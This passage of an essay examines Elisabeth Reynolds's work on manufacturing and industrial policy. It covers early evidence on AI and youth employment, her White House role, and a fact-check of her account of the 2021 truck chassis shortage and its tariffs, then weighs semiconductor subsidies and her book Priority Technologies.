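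The effect on jobs so far looks more like what Reynolds found at the insurer than like a wave of layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans. (Erik Brynjolfsson had been a member of the Task Force.) From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap is mainly due to reduced hiring, and older workers show no comparable gap. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, cites similar effects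 on hiring in Britain. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was behind a decline in youth hiring, according to Head Topics.

The claim that technology is not eliminating work altogether still stands. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that it fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. A shrinking workforce fits the forecast of labor shortages, but pay fits it less well, since hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. The case for stronger labor institutions doesn't depend on the speed of AI, and this evidence doesn't refute it.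 But the Task Force aimed its training proposals mainly at people without four-year degrees, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the losses among young workers whose jobs rely on the kind of knowledge formal education provides. Autor and colleagues had also counted on slow adoption to give governments time to prepare, but for office work that time is now much shorter than they supposed.

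## The National Economic Council and the return to MIT

The Task Force addressed its recommendations to the next presidential administration. Less than four months later, on March 5, 2021, that administration named Reynolds Special Assistant to the President for Manufacturing and Economic Development at the NEC. She intended to expand American manufacturing and help create good jobs "with sustained career paths," as she put it in MIT News' *Elisabeth Reynolds tapped for White House role, joining National Economic Council*. She also saw a chance to put into practice what manufacturing researchers had been recommending for a decade.

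### What a special assistant can decide

Government departments run the programs, spend the money and write the regulations. The NEC's staff bring the departments together, try to settle their disagreements and prepare options for the president. Special assistants are the third rank of senior White House staff, below the deputy assistants and the assistants. A special assistant can call a meeting, press a department to move faster or argue for a proposal, but cannot award a grant or set a tariff.

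J.J. Raynor, who handled manufacturing at the NEC under President Obama, had a similar job. According to a profile by ITIF, a Washington think tank, Raynor coordinated agencies' policies on advanced manufacturing and self-driving vehicles and helped launch a national network of manufacturing institutes.

The Biden administration divided the work on supply chains in the same way. In June 2021 the secretaries of commerce, transportation and agriculture took charge of a new Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force. The NEC was one of four White House offices that worked with them, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and Director of the National Economic Council* (2021).

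This makes Reynolds's contribution hard to isolate. Her MIT profile credits her with helping to develop the administration's manufacturing agenda and broader industrial strategy, including infrastructure, semiconductors and clean energy. According to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, she helped lead the work on national manufacturing strategy. That presumably includes the advanced manufacturing strategy that the White House published in October 2022, the month she left. But "helped" could mean anything from drafting a plan to attending meetings.

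On April 22, 2022, Reynolds met members of a 3D printing trade association and discussed how to get more small and medium-sized federal suppliers to use the technology. Two weeks later the president launched AM Forward, a program with the same purpose. The White House's *Biden Administration Celebrates Launch of AM Forward* (2022) presents 3D printing as a way to make smaller manufacturers more competitive and supply chains more resilient. Reynolds was clearly involved in the policy, though the meeting doesn't show that the program was her idea.

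### The chassis shortage

Reynolds arrived in Washington with plans for reviving manufacturing, but by her own account she worked on supply chain crises "from day one to my final day." She described these crises in a TEDx talk, *How To Actually Fix The U.S. Economy* (Reynolds, 2025). The transcript is dated 2025, but she mentions that Hurricane Milton had struck the night before, which places the talk in October 2024.

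Her most detailed example concerns truck chassis. A chassis is a steel trailer that carries a shipping container behind a truck (US International Trade Commission [USITC], 2021). Without one, a container cannot leave a port by road. Reynolds recalled more than 100 ships anchored off Los Angeles and Long Beach, with too few chassis to move their cargo. American chassis makers had petitioned the government several years earlier, she said, because cheap Chinese imports had wiped out their industry. Then in May 2021 the government imposed a 200 percent tariff on Chinese chassis, which left the country with neither the imports nor enough domestic production to replace them.

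Official records support the outline of this story but not all of the details. The American companies waited less than ten months for the first duty order, not several years. Five of them filed their petitions on July 30, 2020, according to the USITC's *Chassis and Subassemblies from China* (2021).

The tariff consisted of two duties. The first was a 44.32 percent duty to offset Chinese government subsidies, and the Department of Commerce's *Certain Chassis and Subassemblies Thereof From the People's Republic of China* (2021) put it into effect on May 10. The second was for dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. The department's order of July 8, in the Federal Register (2021), set it at 188.05 percent, or 177.05 percent after an adjustment for export subsidies. After that adjustment, the two duties total about 221 percent, so Reynolds's round figure is fair. Only the subsidy duty was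 final in May, but the duties also applied to chassis that had arrived since the department's preliminary rulings in January and March.

Reynolds could not have stopped any of this. Under the Tariff Act of 1930, the Commerce Department issues an order once it has found subsidies or dumping and the USITC, an independent agency, has found that the imports harm an American industry. The USITC voted on the subsidy case on April 13, less than six weeks after her appointment was announced.

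Her figure for the ships is roughly right if it counts all the ships waiting, not just those at anchor. At the height of the congestion in fall 2021, more than 75 were at anchor, according to the National Academies' *Intermodal Chassis Provisioning and Supply Chain Efficiency* (2024). S&P Global's *SoCal container ship queue evaporates amid Lunar New Year slowdown* (2022) reports that the whole queue reached a record 109 on January 9, 2022. It also reports that only four of the 78 ships in the queue a month later were at anchor, so many of the 109 were probably waiting out at sea.

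The duties were only one cause of the trouble. The National Academies also list shortages of port workers, truck drivers and warehouse space. When a warehouse was full, the driver often left the container there on its chassis, sometimes for weeks, and nobody else could use that chassis. The ports therefore needed more chassis to move the same amount of cargo, just as the duties were cutting off the main foreign supply.

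### What happened to the chassis makers

American manufacturers struggled to fill the gap. The USITC's *Chassis and Subassemblies from Mexico, Thailand, and Vietnam* (2026) reports that they could have built 66,416 chassis in 2022 but used only 43 percent of that capacity, while several large customers complained of late deliveries. Hyundai, which makes chassis in Mexico, blamed shortages of parts and workers and the difficulty of expanding after the Chinese suppliers left. Hyundai was fighting new duties on its own products, so it had an interest in this explanation, but officials at three of the American companies had acknowledged supply problems to reporters at the time.

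Then demand collapsed, largely because customers had bought so many chassis during the crisis. Americans bought 79,126 chassis in 2022 and only 16,214 in 2024, when domestic manufacturers used less than 13 percent of their capacity.

Foreign production had also moved. The largest Thai exporter began production in June 2021, a month after the first duty order. One of its customers was CIMC Intermodal Equipment, which had opposed the duties on Chinese imports alongside the Chinese manufacturer CIMC Vehicles. In June 2026 the USITC ruled, with one commissioner dissenting, that imports from Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam were also harming the American industry.

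These figures also cast doubt on Reynolds's remark that Chinese manufacturers "today control 85 percent of the market." American companies had about half of the US market in 2024, and imports from countries other than Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam were low. She may have meant the world market.

Reynolds used the chassis story to show what happens when a country values efficiency over resilience. It also shows the limits of tariffs, because the duties drove out imports within months but did nothing to supply American factories with parts or trained workers. This supports the more direct help for manufacturers that Reynolds recommends. The idle factories of 2024 are a harder problem for her argument, because a country that wants spare capacity for the next crisis needs someone to pay for it in ordinary years.

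### Chips and generic drugs

Her other examples in the talk were semiconductors and generic drugs. About 90 percent of advanced chips came from one company in one region, evidently TSMC in Taiwan. She said many people knew this but did not see it as a problem. She attributed a third of American inflation in 2021 to the car industry and the chip shortage, though car prices can also rise for other reasons. In her introduction to *Priority Technologies*, she writes more cautiously that the shortage contributed to higher car prices and inflation.

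Generic drugs fill 90 percent of American prescriptions, and factories in India and China make 85 percent of their active ingredients. Unlike the biologics in Reynolds's thesis, generic drugs have no patents to protect their makers from price competition. Low prices are good for patients, she argued, but they leave manufacturers little to spend on innovation or a more resilient supply chain. At the beginning of 2024, about 300 drugs were in short supply.

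### Back at MIT

Reynolds is now Professor of the Practice in MIT's urban studies department. Since fall 2023 she has run a seminar with Simon Johnson on technologies important to national and economic security. Johnson, an economist at MIT's business school, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how institutions affect growth. Reynolds also sits on the boards of two institutes in the network that Raynor helped launch, now called Manufacturing USA. One works on advanced fabrics and the other, BioFabUSA, on regenerative medicine. She advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that works on national security and critical technologies.

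Reynolds opened her TEDx talk with the Amoskeag cotton mills in Manchester, New Hampshire, where she grew up. The mills once employed more than 17,000 people but stood boarded up in the 1970s. Companies there now develop ways to manufacture cells, tissues and organs. She used the mills as an example of where American manufacturing could go, but did not say how many people the new work employs.

Reynolds bases her case for industrial strategy on the claim that what is most profitable for a company is not necessarily best for the country. A company has little reason to pay for a second source of chips if it mainly helps other firms keep working during a crisis. Private investors therefore put too little into such things. Reynolds wants the federal government to choose the technologies and industries that matter most and use public money to attract private investment to them, because the government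 will never have enough money to build them alone.

In the talk she estimated that recent federal policy would put about a trillion dollars into the economy over a decade and draw in trillions more from private investors. She called the effort mostly bipartisan. This was true of the infrastructure and semiconductor laws, but no Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained most of the clean-energy subsidies. Republicans cut back many of those subsidies in 2025. Companies may hesitate to build a plant because of a ten-year policy that can change after an election.

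### Her program for manufacturers

Reynolds's first proposal is to help small and medium-sized manufacturers adopt digital technology. Bringing even a fifth of the roughly 250,000 such firms up to date with the most advanced technology would mean reaching 50,000 of them, and she said the country has no mechanism for doing that. A federal program, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, already advises small manufacturers in every state, so she presumably meant that no program operates on that scale. She wants large customers, government and non-profit advisers to share the work. Her plan would also have to overcome the costs that kept small firms in the Task Force's research from buying robots.

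Second, she wants the United States to become a "scale-up nation" as well as a start-up nation. "Learning by Building" makes the same argument, but she is now more hopeful about finance. She said that investors still tend to prefer companies with few physical assets, but that venture capital has begun to flow into manufacturing and governments are finding new ways to fund hardware companies.

Her third proposal is to invest in workers and in technology that augments them instead of replacing them. She recalled a billboard she used to pass on her way to work before the pandemic that, to her, captured the fear that robots would take everyone's jobs. "The robots have not come for everyone's jobs," she told the audience, and she added that more robots would probably have saved lives during the pandemic. Her evidence is about physical robots, so it has little bearing on software that does office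 work. She also said less about how to get companies to choose augmentation when replacing workers is cheaper. The Task Force had at least proposed changes to the tax code.

### Priority Technologies

The seminar led to *Priority Technologies* (Reynolds, 2026), for which Johnson wrote the foreword. In her introduction, excerpted in *6 'priority technologies' to help secure US economic interests*, Reynolds defines a priority technology as one whose development is strategically important to national security, in which she includes economic security, such as protection against the loss of a key supply chain. She argues that the country's technological lead is slipping, mainly because of competition from China.

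| Technology | Author | Main problem | Proposed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | Elsa Olivetti | Heavy dependence on foreign sources, especially China | Better extraction, processing and recycling |
| Semiconductors | Jesús del Alamo | Much of the manufacturing has moved abroad | Rebuild domestic production, including the most advanced chips |
| Biomanufacturing | J. Christopher Love | Strong research but too little manufacturing | Smaller, more flexible plants |
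| Quantum computing | William Oliver and Jonathan Ruane | Less public investment than China | More research funding and stronger supply chains for components |
| Drones | Fiona Murray | American inventions, but much of the production is in China | Rebuild production at scale |
| Advanced manufacturing | Elisabeth Reynolds | Disrupted supply chains, geopolitical tension and rising energy demand | Digital production, including AI, robotics and 3D printing |

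Unlike the other five subjects, Reynolds's subject, advanced manufacturing, is a way of making things rather than a product, and progress in it could help with all of them. Her chapter argues that national security and economic competitiveness both depend on it. She discussed the chapter in the CSIS podcast episode *The Next Industrial Revolution*, explaining why innovation is not enough without factories, skilled workers, resilient supply chains and strong institutions.

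Her argument about what a country loses when it loses its factories has changed since her thesis, in which she found little sign that research in biologics follows production. In the TEDx talk she said that studies of many industries had proved that manufacturing and innovation are tightly linked, a stronger claim than her own early evidence supports. Her argument about chips is easier to defend, because a country can keep its best designers and still run out of chips. She says in MIT's *How to expand the US economy* that people thought the United States could give up chip manufacturing and stay ahead in design, but this left the country "quite vulnerable."

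The six technologies don't include AI or nuclear energy. Reynolds writes that both "could easily have been included," but that other MIT researchers address them elsewhere. Johnson calls the list partial. The six came out of discussions at MIT and match work its researchers were already doing. That is a sensible way to find good authors, but it doesn't show that these technologies deserve public money more than others.

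The book discusses AI as a production tool and considers its effect on jobs. In the introduction, Reynolds describes a shortage of trained workers at every level of education. She expects retirement, low birth rates and reduced immigration to prolong it. She writes that AI will affect every industry in the book, but that its effect on the labor force "remains uncertain." She is more guarded here than in her 2024 remark about robots. She leaves open whether AI will ease the shortage or make some of the training she recommends obsolete.

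### Whether governments choose well

The usual objection to industrial strategy is that officials are bad at picking industries. They know less about a business than its investors do, companies lobby them for help, and they find it hard to stop paying when a project fails. The subsidies can then cost more than they return.

Johnson raises part of this objection in his foreword to the book, printed in *An Excerpt from Priority Technologies*. He asks what the proposals would cost, how much other industries would benefit, and why private companies wouldn't do the work anyway. He also says nobody can know which technology will prove decisive. France had the world's largest air force in the early 1920s, but its planes were obsolete by the 1930s. Johnson would therefore put money into training scientists, who can switch to a new problem, and into technologies that help others advance.

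This reduces but does not remove the need to pick winners. Johnson names semiconductors as a technology that helps others advance, and most people would agree. But a grant for a chip factory goes to a particular company with a particular plan, and either can fail.

Reynolds replies that private investors have already neglected areas the country depends on, and that the government is trying to draw them in rather than replace them. She also cites chip production, telling MIT that rebuilding it had been "a successful strategy in recent years." The CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in the summer of 2022 while she was at the NEC, provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a tax credit for new plants.

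The early results are mixed. In late 2024, TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona of a kind no American plant had made for years. But TSMC had announced the plant in 2020, two years before the Act, so the subsidies were not solely responsible for it. Intel, which won the largest grant, said in early 2025 that its first Ohio plant would not open until 2030 or 2031. Reynolds helped develop the administration's semiconductor policy, so she is not a neutral judge of it.

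Reynolds defends the subsidies largely as insurance, so comparing them with the factories' profits would be too narrow a test. A plant in Arizona could be worth its subsidy even if it never matches Taiwan's costs, provided it keeps car factories and hospitals supplied when Taiwan cannot. But almost any domestic factory could be defended as insurance to some degree, including the chassis plants that stood mostly idle in 2024. To justify a particular subsidy, Reynolds would need to estimate how likely the disruption is, how much of the damage the plant would prevent, and whether a stockpile or a second foreign supplier would do the same job for less.
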